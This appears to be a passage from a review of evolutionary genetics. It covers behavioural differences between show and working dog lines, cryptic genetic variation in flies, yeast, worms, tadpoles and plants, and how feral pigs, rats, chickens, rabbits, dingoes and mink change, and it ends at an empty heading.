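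The working dogs scored higher on every trait except aggressiveness. The largest gaps were in playfulness and in boldness, a combined measure of how playful, curious, fearless and sociable a dog is. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen working dog would outscore a randomly chosen show dog about 75% of the time for boldness and 78% for playfulness. Earlier studies linked higher boldness scores to success in working trials. The result may not hold for other breeds, since field Labradors were the less curious type in the retriever study.

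Breeders may have caused the gap partly on purpose. In a survey that Marinescu and colleagues cite, Meyer matched the stated goals of 163 German shepherd breeders with test results for 4,131 dogs. Breeding for shows was associated with low boldness, and breeding for trials and training with high boldness. A calmer dog is easier to handle in the ring and at home, so some show breeders may have selected against boldness instead of ignoring it.

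Selection for coat colour could also have changed behaviour. The clusters differed most in a stretch of chromosome 24 that includes *ASIP*, a gene that affects coat colour. At one position there, one version made up 99% of the copies in show dogs and 36% in working dogs. About 79% of the show dogs were black and brown, while the most common colour among working dogs was grey, at 42%. The same stretch contains a gene whose loss makes mice more anxious. Breeders who favoured certain coats could have spread nearby variants that affect behaviour, because neighbouring DNA tends to pass to offspring together.

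The study doesn't establish that this happened. Its clearest signal for boldness was on chromosome 1 and appeared only among the show dogs. That signal lies near a gene that affects fur length and shedding, but the researchers had no records of the dogs' coat length, so they couldn't check for a connection. Comparing show dogs with one another also couldn't reveal the effect of a variant that nearly all of them carry.

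*Unravelling selection signatures in a single dog breed* compares two populations of German shepherds, only one of which breeders had systematically selected for behaviour. It found signs of recent selection on chromosomes 4 and 19, with the strongest signals in genes related to behaviour. Comparing dogs of one breed helps because different breeds differ in looks as well as behaviour. But the selected dogs came from the Swedish armed forces and the others were mostly British pets, so the two populations may differ for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Signs of selection in DNA also don't show how that selection changed the dogs' behaviour.

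Differences in training could still have affected the results for the dogs sorted by DNA. The dogs were typically about 16 months old at the test, and Marinescu and colleagues did not know how their owners had trained them. Earlier work had found that German shepherds were bolder if their owners had experience with working dogs. Marinescu and colleagues think training is unlikely to have distorted their results much, because they also searched for genetic associations within each cluster, where dogs have comparable training. That is a reasonable defence of the associations, but it does not apply to the gap in average boldness between the clusters, which differences in training could have widened.

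### How to separate genes from training

None of these studies shows that a show-bred dog fails at work because of its genes. Most measured personality, which is only indirect evidence of how well a dog retrieves or herds. Titles won in working trials are no better as evidence, because owners may never enter their show dogs. Testing untrained dogs at work would not settle the question either, because inherited herding tendencies need targeted training to develop fully, according to *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background*, a review of herding dogs.

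Lofgren and colleagues suggest raising and training dogs from both the show and gundog strains in each of three settings, as pets, show dogs and gundogs, and then recording their behaviour. Researchers should split each litter at random among the settings, and the people who score the dogs should not know which strain they come from. As in the common-garden experiments on hatchery fish, any gap in retrieving between the strains that remains after the same gundog training must come from the parents. If the gap changes a great deal with the setting, there is also genotype-by-environment interaction in the strict sense.

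Mothers could still influence their puppies through the womb or early care. Researchers could check this by crossing the lines in both directions, as Christie and colleagues did with steelhead. The experiment would also have to be large. It would need about 45 dogs from each line in a given setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, as in the goldens, and about 400 from each line to detect a gap of 0.2, as in the Labradors. Both numbers would be higher if many of the dogs were littermates.

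Even a clear inherited difference could be due to drift, a founder effect or selection for looks. Researchers could test whether selection for looks is responsible by estimating the genetic correlation between show success and working success in a single population whose dogs do both. If close relatives of show winners work worse than other dogs with similar training, selecting for the show ring should lower working ability. If they work equally well, drift or a founder effect becomes the more likely explanation.

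## Genetic variation that stays hidden until conditions change

Some genetic differences have little or no effect on a trait in a population's usual conditions but influence it in unusual ones. Geneticists call this cryptic genetic variation. Holstein bulls' differences in breeding value are not cryptic in this sense, because breeders can detect them both in barns and on pasture, even where the bulls' ranking changes. Cryptic variation doesn't require any special kind of gene. Its effects depend on conditions, which can be the environment, making it a case of genotype-by-environment interaction, or the other genes that an individual carries. It differs from other conditional variation in that the conditions that reveal it have been rare or absent in the population's history, so selection has had little opportunity to remove the harmful gene versions or spread the useful ones.

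### Three genotypes in two environments

Suppose a fish gene has two versions, *A* and *a*, that have the same effect on length at the usual temperature. In rare hot years, each copy of *A* adds 1 cm to a fish's length and each copy of *a* subtracts 1 cm.

| Genotype | Share of the population | Average length, usual temperature | Average length, hot year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 10 cm | 12 cm |
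| Aa | 50% | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| aa | 25% | 10 cm | 8 cm |
| Genetic variance | | 0 | 2 |

The genetic variance in the hot year is ¼ × 2² + ½ × 0² + ¼ × 2² = 2. If differences in food and other chance factors add a variance of 2 in both environments, heritability is 0 at the usual temperature and 0.5 in the heat. By the breeder's equation, breeding from parents 1 cm longer than average does not increase average length in usual years but increases it by 0.5 cm in a hot one. Selection for length in usual years also leaves both versions of the gene about as common as before, however long it continues. The population averages 10 cm in both environments, so a biologist who recorded only averages would miss the change.

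Cryptic variation is a property of a population. An AA fish that grows to 12 cm instead of 10 shows its own reaction norm, but a single fish cannot show the variance in the bottom row. If every fish were AA, the heat would make them all 2 cm longer and reveal no genetic variation. A dramatic change in one genotype, or in one language model given unfamiliar instructions, is therefore not evidence of cryptic variation. Researchers have to compare several genotypes in both conditions to find it. Cryptic variation is still connected to reaction norms, because the variance changes only if genotypes respond differently. *Dissecting the Genetic Regulation of Yeast Growth Plasticity* (Zan and Carlborg, 2020) describes such differences between yeast genotypes, some of which grow much the same on different media while others do not.

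New combinations of genes can also expose hidden variation, as a hot year can. A recessive gene version affects only individuals with two copies of it. If this version makes up 1% of the gene's copies in a population, about 2% of individuals carry one copy without effect, and one in 10,000 has two. Among the offspring of a brother and sister, about one in 390 has two. Geneticists saw a similar effect across many genes when they crossed teosinte, the wild ancestor of maize, with one inbred maize strain. The teosinte plants had looked alike, but their offspring varied considerably in the shape of their branches and flower heads.

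### How hidden variation builds up

The British biologist C. H. Waddington noticed that wild animals of one species vary little in form. If the usual form is the best one, selection works against individuals that depart from it, and so favours any mechanism that keeps development on course despite disturbances. Waddington called the result canalization. Some of these mechanisms protect a single trait. For example, the fruit fly gene *shavenbaby* has a stretch of regulatory DNA that is mostly superfluous in ideal conditions, but flies need it to develop normally under heat or cold stress. Other mechanisms are more general. A capacitor, named after the electrical component that stores charge, is a gene that masks the effects of variants in many other genes. When a capacitor fails, many of those effects can appear at once.

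Hidden variation also builds up without any mechanism to mask it. Suppose a mutation changes how an enzyme works only above 35 °C, in a population that lives at 20 °C. The mutation has no effect there, so selection can't act on it, and chance alone determines whether it becomes common. The amount of variation that accumulates this way depends on population size, the mutation rate and the share of mutations whose effects depend on conditions.

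That share may be large. Proteins respond unevenly to temperature and acidity, and many genes have overlapping functions, so damage to one has no effect while another still does its job. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* (2025) identifies such gene families and gene regulatory networks as the most likely places for hidden variants to accumulate. In simulations by Bergman and Siegal (2003), gene networks produced cryptic variation even without selection for buffering. Finding cryptic variation in a species therefore doesn't show that the species evolved a way to suppress it.

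### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

In 1953 Waddington reported exposing developing fruit flies to a heat shock, after which some grew up with an altered pattern of wing veins. He bred from the flies with the most extreme change, shocked their offspring and selected again. Eventually the selected lines had altered veins without any heat shock. A second experiment used ether vapour, which made some body parts develop like others, and selection again produced flies that showed the change without the treatment. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation.

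Ordinary selection can explain this result, although it looks as if the flies inherited a change that their ancestors had acquired. Suppose many genes each add a little to a score, and a fly's veins change only if its score exceeds 10. In the original population the scores run from 0 to 8, so every fly looks normal. The heat shock adds 5, so flies whose own score is above 5 show the altered veins. The heat only let Waddington identify these flies. Breeding from them raises the average score and combines gene versions that had been in different flies. After enough generations, some flies score above 10 without the shock. If this explanation is right, the same selection should achieve little in a highly inbred line, where the flies hardly differ in score.

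Selection on hidden variation can also create a new response to the environment. Ordinary temperatures don't affect the colour of caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm, a moth, but Suzuki and Nijhout used heat shock to reveal colour differences among them. After 13 generations of selection, they had a line whose colour changed with temperature within the ordinary range. Unlike Waddington's flies, which came to show the selected trait without a trigger, the hornworms gained a steeper reaction norm, similar to one found naturally in a related species.

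### Hsp90 in flies and cavefish

The best-known candidate for a capacitor is Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shape. It interacts directly or indirectly with about 10% of an organism's proteins, according to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (2025). *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* summarises a 1998 study by Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist of fruit flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene. A small share of the flies had deformities, in several parts of the body. Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the deformed flies, and after several generations nearly all the flies had the deformity, even when they had normal Hsp90 again. A drug that blocks Hsp90 gave similar results.

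*Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (2012) points out that different strains of flies developed different deformities, as one would expect if each strain had its own hidden variants. The commentary also describes a more ambitious interpretation, that hidden variation appears in harsh new conditions, when a population most needs variation for selection to act on. This would happen because stress damages proteins, so a stressed animal needs more Hsp90 than it has.

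New mutations may have caused some of the original deformities, but they are unlikely to be the general explanation. Loss of Hsp90 also disrupts small RNA molecules that suppress mobile DNA, which can copy or move itself to new places in the genome. If mobile DNA damaged genes during the experiment, the resulting deformities would be evidence of how mutations arise, not of how populations store variation. Two later findings weaken this serious objection. In yeast, researchers confirmed that some of the variants revealed by blocking Hsp90 had existed beforehand. There is also evidence that activating mobile DNA takes a greater loss of Hsp90 than revealing hidden variation does.

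Existing variants can also combine with new mutations to produce a trait. In *Diverse genetic architectures lead to the same cryptic phenotype*, Taylor, Phan and colleagues (2016) traced the causes of 17 separate appearances of one unusual colony type in a yeast cross. In eight cases, a new mutation had combined with one or more cryptic variants. In the other nine, an unusual combination of cryptic variants was enough.

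Biologists also disagree about whether Hsp90 is a general buffer. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (2016) recounts that they first thought it suppressed the effects of all kinds of genetic differences. But selection has already removed from living populations many of the variants that did harm while Hsp90 was working, so those that remain are disproportionately the ones it masks. Blocking Hsp90 could therefore increase visible variation even if the protein amplifies the effects of new mutations as often as it masks them.

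Richardson and colleagues (2013) found such a case with another yeast protein, HTZ1. Lines that had accumulated mutations largely free of selection looked different with and without HTZ1, but they were equally diverse in both conditions. Experiments in flies suggest that many genes besides Hsp90 can mask variation elsewhere in the genome. *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility* (2026) reports that one yeast gene weakens the effects of some new mutations and strengthens those of others.

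Hidden variation may be useless to a population if it only produces deformed animals. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, tested this on six closely related fly lines selected for or against a deformed eye. The deformity was up to 120 times as common in some lines as in others, but they found no measurable differences in viability, lifespan or competitive ability. A deformed eye may do little harm in a laboratory bottle but a lot in the wild, so the result shows only that the variants had no large harmful side effects.

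In Mexican cavefish, the revealed trait could have been an advantage. The species has a surface form with eyes and a blind form that lives in caves. Rohner and colleagues (2013) raised embryos of the surface form with a drug that blocks Hsp90, and eye size became more variable. Water as low in dissolved salts as the cave water had the same effect, and it also triggered a response similar to the one caused by heat shock. Eyes take energy to build and maintain, so in the dark selection could have favoured the fish with the smallest ones. To show that cavefish lost their eyes this way, researchers would need to find that the variants revealed in surface fish are among those that made the cave form blind.

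### Hidden differences in worms and yeast

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lays its eggs through an opening called the vulva. Six cells can form it, and in every strain three normally do. Milloz and colleagues (2008) disturbed the process with mutations and by using a laser to destroy the cell that sends the main signal. Strains that had looked identical now differed markedly in how many cells took part and when. Even in undisturbed worms, the activity of one of the signalling pathways differed about twofold between strains, without affecting the finished organ. The variation was not visible in the vulva, but measuring the pathway could have detected it before the process was disturbed.

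A variant whose effect on one trait is hidden may visibly affect another. Duveau and Félix (2012), in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*, traced part of the hidden difference in the vulva to a gene called *nath-10*. One version of the gene also changes the number of sperm and the rate of egg laying, and gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection on these traits probably made that version common in the standard laboratory strain. Hidden variation can therefore accumulate through selection as well as by chance.

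Experiments in yeast can be much larger. Zan and Carlborg (2020), in *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, reanalysed growth data from 4,390 offspring of a cross between a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain, each grown on 20 media. They found 311 places in the genome where inheriting one parent's version rather than the other's affected growth on at least one medium. The size of the effect depended on the medium at 307 of these places. Heritability ranged from 0.09 on one medium to 0.70 on another.

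Much of the change involved a few "hubs", places in the genome that interact with many others. On a medium containing indoleacetic acid, a plant hormone, one hub interacted with seven other places. Differences at those places had large effects on growth in yeast with one version of the hub, but the other version largely masked them. The heritability of growth differed by 0.38 between the two groups. The gap was 0.13 on a medium with formamide and 0.06 on one with the sugar raffinose. A gene can thus act as a capacitor, masking the effects of other variants, in one environment and hardly at all in another.

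Media on which more of these interactions were active also tended to have more genetic variance in growth. The published p-value for this link is very small (5.6 × 10⁻³¹), but it comes from comparing all 190 pairs of the same 20 media, and the pairs are not independent because they share media. Interactions are also harder to detect than the effects of single places in the genome, so some that seem to switch off may only have become too weak to measure. Zan and Carlborg acknowledge that the results come from a single cross. No one knows how often the strains' ancestors met conditions like these, so the experiment is strong evidence that conditional effects are common in this cross, but not that selection had never acted on them.

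### Tadpoles on a new diet

Most tadpoles eat plants and debris, but those of the American spadefoot toads in the genus *Spea* can also develop into carnivores with large jaw muscles and a short gut. The ancestors of *Spea* cannot be studied in experiments, so Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and Crespi used a related species that has kept the old diet, *Scaphiopus couchii* (*Diet and hormonal manipulation reveal cryptic genetic variation*, 2010). They raised tadpoles from nine families on fish food that resembled debris, on brine shrimp, or on the fish food with an added stress hormone. The heritability of body size, stage of development and gut length rose on the shrimp diet. The hormone also seemed to help reveal hidden genetic variation.

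In *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with another relative, *Scaphiopus holbrookii*, and also varied crowding. Each container held three or eight siblings, with as much food as they could eat. The table shows the estimated heritabilities.

| Trait | Three tadpoles, old diet | Three tadpoles, shrimp | Eight tadpoles, old diet | Eight tadpoles, shrimp |
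|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The shrimp diet raised heritability for the three traits that differ in *Spea* carnivores when containers were crowded, and lowered it when they were not. If both results hold, a new diet can reveal or suppress variation depending on what else the tadpoles experience. Terry and colleagues note that *Spea* carnivores usually live in crowded ponds with plenty of shrimp, where selection would have had the most variation to act on.

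The estimates are much less certain than the p-values make them look. Every p-value is below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but these come from comparing thousands of simulated heritabilities, and researchers can make such a p-value smaller just by running more simulations. The underlying data come from eight clutches of eggs. Both tadpole studies also estimated broad-sense heritability from full siblings, which share a mother as well as many genes. If some mothers' eggs cope better with shrimp, that difference between mothers looks like genetic variation in the offspring.

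### Whether novelty or stress reveals variation

If hidden variation builds up because selection has never acted on it, then how much of it a condition reveals depends on how rare that condition has been, not how harsh it is. Biologists often expect harsh conditions to reveal hidden variation, but harsh conditions can be common. A population that meets drought every few years will already have adapted to it, and selection will have acted on the variants that drought reveals. Conversely, a population that reaches an island with new food and no predators is in novel conditions without being under stress.

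In *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?*, Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023) combined 37 comparisons of usual and novel environments from 21 studies, almost half of them on insects. They found no general increase in genetic variance in novel environments. The average standardised change was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.36). The change did not differ significantly between entirely new conditions, such as an unfamiliar food, and extreme versions of familiar ones, such as an unusual temperature.

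The studies' methods mattered more. Additive genetic variance fell in novel environments in the studies that isolated it (−0.45, with an interval from −0.86 to −0.04). Riley and colleagues report an increase in the studies that used broader measures (0.40), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.98, so the increase could easily be chance. The broader measures include effects of mothers and of gene combinations, and inbred families may also suffer more in bad conditions. Additive variance may fall because stressed animals all react in much the same way. Riley and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of stress and novelty because most of the novel environments were also stressful.

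The average effect of novel conditions was near zero, but results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Some conditions therefore probably reveal genetic variation while others suppress it, and researchers can't assume that an unfamiliar environment will reveal it.

A new environment's effect on genetic variance can also differ between traits of the same plants. Walter, Monro and colleagues (2026), in *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance*, planted about 19,000 seeds of two daisy species at four elevations on Mount Etna. One species normally grows low on the mountain and the other high up. At its home elevation, each species had almost no additive genetic variance in survival. At the other species' home elevation, where fewer seedlings survived, the variance was clearly higher. But the time seedlings took to grow ten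 leaves had more additive genetic variance at home and almost none at the other species' home elevation.

Part of the rise in survival variance comes from how it was calculated. Walter and colleagues divided the variance by the square of average survival, so if survival halves, the figure quadruples even when the differences between families stay the same. Their measure is still the right one for predicting evolution, because selection acts on how well a plant does relative to others. The more useful finding may be that families that developed faster at home also tended to survive better in the new environment. As with the signalling pathway in worms, a trait that varied in familiar conditions partly predicted how another trait, which had not varied there, would differ in new ones.

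### When revealed variation helps and when it harms

The same increase in variance can harm or help a population. Suppose the best value of a trait is 10, and a population averages 10 with a variance of 1. If values follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of individuals are more than 3 units from the best value. If new conditions double the variance without changing the average, 3.4% are. But if the new conditions also move the best value to 13, the extra variance helps, because 1.7% of individuals now reach 13 or more instead of 0.1%, and selection can build on them. The harmful effect is one proposed reason why diseases such as diabetes and asthma have become common, since modern diets and surroundings may reveal gene versions that used to do no harm, but the evidence is still limited.

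Laboratory experiments confirm that hidden variation can speed up adaptation. Researchers let populations of ribozymes, RNA molecules that work as enzymes, accumulate mutations that did not affect their usual task. These populations then adapted to a new task faster than populations without such mutations. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes a similar test in bacteria, in which researchers selected a yellow fluorescent protein to glow green. In both cases the researchers set the new task and kept the population going, whereas a wild population may die out before it can adapt.

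Revealed variation will usually have a mixture of helpful and harmful effects, because there is no reason for variants to be useful in conditions that played no part in making them common. When researchers blocked Hsp90 in genetically diverse yeast strains, growth improved in some conditions and got worse in others, according to *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024).

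A population's history can improve its mix of hidden variants. If the conditions that reveal these variants recur occasionally, selection removes the most harmful ones each time, so those that remain are more likely to be harmless or useful. Masel (2006) showed in a model that this can happen under a wide range of realistic assumptions. But if the conditions are so rare that a variant can spread by chance through the whole population between occurrences, even a variant that is lethal in those conditions can end up in every individual. Selection then cannot remove it when the conditions return, because no individual lacks it.

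## Domestic animals that go wild

Domestic animals sometimes escape or are released, and a few start lasting populations. Feralization is the establishment of a domestic population that lives and breeds without human care, and the changes that follow. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia et al., 2019) applies the term even to cats and horses that people occasionally feed, and to populations in cities or on farmland. The important change for evolution is that people have stopped trying to help the animals reproduce.

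Early naturalists reported that feral animals always revert to the form of their wild ancestors, though Darwin had doubts. Part of the confusion is that "reverting" can mean three things. Suppose a sow escapes from a farm. If she builds a nest before giving birth, as wild sows do, she is using a behaviour she inherited but could not show in her pen. If the wariest of her descendants leave the most young, natural selection makes the herd warier by acting on variation the herd already had. If she mates with a wild boar, half of her piglets' genes come from a wild animal. All three changes make the herd seem wilder, but only nest-building can appear without a change in the herd's genes.

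### Behaviour that captivity left unused

In 1978, researchers settled a small population of domestic pigs in an enclosure near Edinburgh that included woodland and bog. *The behaviour of pigs in a semi-natural environment* (Stolba and Wood-Gush, 1989) describes 13 groups studied there over three and a half years. A typical group had a boar, four sows, a younger boar and a young female. Staff fed the pigs but handled them as little as possible, and let the sows decide when to wean their piglets. The pigs showed most of the behaviour of the European wild boar. *The effect of bedding on the behaviour and welfare of pigs* cites this work for the finding that pigs with enough space can spend more than half of the day foraging and exploring, even when they are fully fed. Natural selection had little chance to act in so few years, particularly since the pigs had a steady supply of food, so they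 must already have had the capacity for most of this behaviour when they left the farm.

Laboratory rats show how quickly wild behaviour can appear. Berdoy's documentary *The Laboratory Rat* followed rats for several months after their release into a large outdoor enclosure, where they had to compete for food, shelter and mates. According to *Housing and husbandry*, guidance from NC3Rs, a British centre for improving animal research, the rats were digging burrows and moving with the hopping gait of wild rats within a few hours. Their ancestors had lived for many generations in laboratories where they couldn't dig. Selection can't explain a change within hours, because no rat had yet bred in the enclosure.

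More systematic comparisons are consistent with the film. Albino rats in an outdoor pen dug burrows that matched those of wild rats in size, layout and order of construction. Growing up outdoors made no difference to their burrows, although rats dug more efficiently the second time. The albino population in the pen also stayed stable for two years.

Even tameness depends partly on how a rat grows up. When researchers raised highly inbred laboratory rats in a large tank of earth, the adults fled from the slightest noise or movement, unlike rats from wire cages. Such rats hardly differ genetically, so selection had almost nothing to work on. This was a surprise observation rather than a planned test, but it suggests that the cage itself causes some of a laboratory rat's calm. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* prefers a definition of domestication that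 leaves out such effects, because any animal in captivity experiences them. (A fine-tuned language model that drifts back towards its base model is perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI, and a later section covers it.)

According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, domestic rats have the full range of wild behaviour but differ from wild rats in how strongly they show it, and wild rats dominate them when the two meet. Selection in the laboratory seems to have changed how timid or aggressive rats are without removing any behaviour. That is plausible for burrowing, since a caged rat gains nothing from being unable to dig and, as with show dogs, relaxed selection alone should not remove a behaviour quickly.

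### Chickens on Kauai

Brooding in hens is different because breeders had a reason to get rid of it. A hen that sits on her eggs stops laying, so selection for egg production also reduced brooding. Farms can hatch eggs in incubators, but a feral population will die out unless its hens brood.

Tropical storms in the 1980s and 1990s let domestic chickens loose on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. They bred with a small population that was probably Red Junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, which had lived on the island since about 1200. The feral birds today are mostly of domestic origin. In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (2016), Johnsson, Gering and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 23 of them and looked for selective sweeps. In a sweep, selection spreads one version of a gene, along with the DNA around it, until nearly every bird carries it, which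 leaves a stretch of DNA with unusually little variation.

One of their methods found 37 such stretches, only eight of which overlapped those it found in domestic chickens as a whole. About 25 of the 37 seemed to come from domestic birds and six from junglefowl. At two genes where nearly all modern domestic chickens carry the same mutation, the feral birds still had both the mutation and the older version. Johnsson and colleagues conclude that adapting to the wild did not require reversing the changes of domestication. Selection seems to have acted mainly on other genes, which still varied among domestic chickens.

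Eight overlaps are still more than we would expect by chance, since the domestic stretches make up only about 1% of the genome. But the feral birds may have inherited DNA that was already uniform in their domestic ancestors. If so, we can't learn anything about life in the wild from those eight overlaps.

Some of the other stretches may also be older than the feral population. Johnsson and colleagues warn that without DNA from before the storms, it is almost impossible to be sure that a stretch is a real sweep, and that earlier selection on the junglefowl could have caused some of these stretches. The feral population has also had little time to evolve. If chickens average one generation a year, a gene version could rise from 10% to 95% of all copies in 25 generations only if each copy increased a bird's surviving offspring by more than 20%. Selection that strong is possible for a trait like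 brooding but unlikely at dozens of places in the genome at once.

Crosses between junglefowl and laying hens had already linked brooding to four regions of the genome, so the difference is at least partly inherited, and a quiet nest won't make every laying hen brood. One of those regions overlapped with selective sweeps in the feral birds. Another sweep contains the gene *SEMA3A*, whose activity was correlated with brooding in the cross. The researchers used two methods to trace the ancestry of that sweep. One suggested that it came from junglefowl, but by the other it was closer to domestic chickens. Brooding may therefore have recovered through selection on the domestic birds' own variation, genes from junglefowl, or both.

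### Rabbits and the releases that failed

Rabbits provide stronger evidence that selection in the wild removes the products of domestication. Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations*, sequenced 297 wild, domestic and feral rabbits from three continents. Gene versions that had become more common during domestication tended to become rarer again in the feral populations. Interbreeding with wild rabbits can cause some of this by itself. If 60% of a feral population's DNA comes from domestic rabbits, a gene version that all domestic rabbits and no wild ones carry should make up about 60% of the copies of that gene. If it makes up only 10%, selection or chance must have reduced it, and chance is an unlikely explanation if the same thing happens at many genes.

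Selection seems to have removed domestic traits from feral rabbits more thoroughly when those traits were more dangerous. Feral populations typically contain no albino or fully black rabbits, according to Uppsala University's *From pets to pests* (2024), but some feral rabbits carry a mutation that makes the coat paler and hardly affects camouflage. Selection mostly acted on different parts of the genome in each population, but some of the strongest signals of selection shared by several populations were at genes involved in the nervous system. Andrade infers that selection removed variants linked to tameness. This is reasonable given what the genes do, but a direct test would have to compare the behaviour of feral and domestic rabbits raised in the same way.

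All six feral rabbit populations in the study had both domestic and wild ancestors. The researchers had expected to find domestic rabbits that had readapted to the wild on their own. In 2019, Gering and colleagues had listed Australian rabbits as an example of feral animals descended from a single domestic stock. They may have meant other populations, but mixed ancestry is also easy to miss.

All six populations survived, and the failed releases left no rabbits to sequence. Suppose wild ancestry made no difference to survival. If half of all releases had included animals with wild ancestry, the chance that all six surviving populations had it would be less than 2%. If four-fifths had, the chance would be 26%, and the pattern would be weak evidence that wild ancestry helps. To tell which proportion is closer to the truth, researchers need to know the ancestry of the rabbits in the failed releases.

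Settlers brought domestic rabbits to Australia from 1788 onwards, but these spread only locally, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. The invasion of the continent began after Thomas Austin imported 24 rabbits with wild ancestry in 1859. According to a PLOS article on a genetic study of those rabbits, the researchers concluded that a genotype better suited to Australia's dry country had arrived. The history fits that explanation but is not a controlled comparison, because the releases also differed in place and date.

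All research on feral animals has the same problem, because it can only study populations that survived. The chickens on Kauai, for example, could only have persisted if enough hens were good brooders. Studying feral populations can show how the survivors changed, but not how likely an escaped domestic animal is to survive or to recover a lost behaviour.

### Dingoes

Dingoes are a better test of selection where there are no wild relatives. They descend from domestic dogs, no wolves live in Australia, and no other dogs arrived until Europeans brought them about 200 years ago. In *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) sequenced ten dingoes and compared them with dogs and wolves from around the world. They estimate that dingoes separated from Indonesian village dogs about 8,300 years ago (range 5,400 to 11,200), and take this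 as roughly when dingoes reached Australia. But the two populations could have separated earlier than that, and other evidence shows only that dingoes have been in Australia for at least 3,500 years.

The study identifies 50 genes that selection seems to have favoured in dingoes. Many are involved in digestion and metabolism, which suggests a change of diet. At 13 of the 50, the frequencies of the gene versions in dingoes differ from those in dogs but not from those in wolves. These 13 are the best candidates for a return to the wild state, though drift could explain the pattern at some of them because the dingo population was small for a long time.

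Dingoes also resemble wolves in ways that their ancestors may never have lost. They lack the extra copies of a starch-digesting gene that many dogs have, but dogs gained those copies in farming societies, after domestication, and the dingoes' ancestors may never have had them. Dingoes also hunt kangaroos and cattle with the tactics wolves use on large prey. The DNA of living dingoes doesn't show whether their ancestors lost those tactics and regained them through selection or kept them all along, as laboratory rats kept burrowing.

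### Brain size in feral mink

Domestic mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives. Most older studies found that feral populations did not regain the lost brain size, and Gering and colleagues list dingoes as the exception among mammals. They suggest that other feral populations may have lacked the genetic variation or the time. Feral pigs in Sardinia have since proved a partial exception. They have larger brains and more densely packed neurons in the areas for smell, but their brains lack some functions of a wild boar's.

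Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues report a stronger case in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (2023). Farmers have commonly bred American mink for fur since the 1920s, and escaped animals had established themselves in Poland by the end of the 1970s. The researchers compared 292 skulls of wild American, farmed Polish and feral Polish mink. They measured braincase volume by filling the skulls with small steel beads, then divided it by the cube of skull length to allow for body size. This relative volume was 23% smaller in farmed males and 29% smaller in farmed females than in wild mink. In feral mink, after more than 40 generations, it was only 7% and 8% smaller.

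The unadjusted measurements give a different impression. The table sets wild mink of each sex at 100.

| | Wild | Farm | Feral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull length, males | 100 | 115 | 107 |
| Braincase volume, males | 100 | 114 | 114 |
| Skull length, females | 100 | 117 | 107 |
| Braincase volume, females | 100 | 117 | 113 |

Feral mink have braincases no larger than those of farm mink, but their bodies are smaller, so their braincases are larger in proportion, as Pohle and colleagues explain. Dividing by the cube of skull length probably also exaggerates the original loss, because larger mink have proportionally smaller braincases even in the wild. Wild males have skulls 13% longer than those of wild females, which would make their braincases 43% larger if everything grew in proportion, but they are only 24% larger. If that relationship also holds for farm mink, their braincases are about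 10% smaller than expected for their skull length, and those of feral mink are about as large as expected. After this rough correction, relative braincase size still falls on farms and recovers in the wild.

The cause of the recovery is uncertain. Interbreeding with native wild mink is not a plausible explanation, because the species is not native to Europe. Selection may have favoured smaller bodies, or feral mink may grow less because they eat less than farm mink, which would need no genetic change. Raising the young of both groups on the same feed would help to distinguish these two explanations. If genes are responsible, mink may have recovered when other species did not because farmers had bred them for only a few decades. They probably kept much of the genetic variation that pigs lost over thousands of years.

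### Similar traits from different genes

Gering and colleagues argue that feralization is not simply domestication in reverse. Some of their best evidence comes from rice. Wild rice drops its seeds, but farmers selected plants that keep them until harvest, largely because of a change in one gene. Weedy rice, the feral form, drops its seeds again. In the United States, two groups of weedy rice do so through changes elsewhere in the genome, and the changes differ between the groups. In Southeast Asia, weedy rice partly regained the original version of the gene by crossing with wild rice. A biologist could not tell these cases apart from the seed dropping alone. Feral conditions may also expose cryptic variation, as *The New Is Old* suggests for weedy rice.

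Selection in the wild can even favour a domestic trait. Researchers have tracked family relationships among the Soay sheep on one island since the 1960s, so they can observe selection directly instead of inferring it from DNA. Dark sheep are larger, and large sheep do better, yet the light coat that breeders once selected is becoming more common. Sheep tend to inherit the dark coat together with nearby gene variants that increase size but reduce reproductive success.

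Feral populations may also develop forms that neither their wild nor their domestic ancestors had. *From wild to domestic and in between* finds that the skulls of feral rabbits vary more outside the species' native range, and tend to vary more the farther the population lives from that range. New predators and surroundings could explain this, but so could weaker selection where there are few large predators.

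### How to tell lost behaviour from unused behaviour

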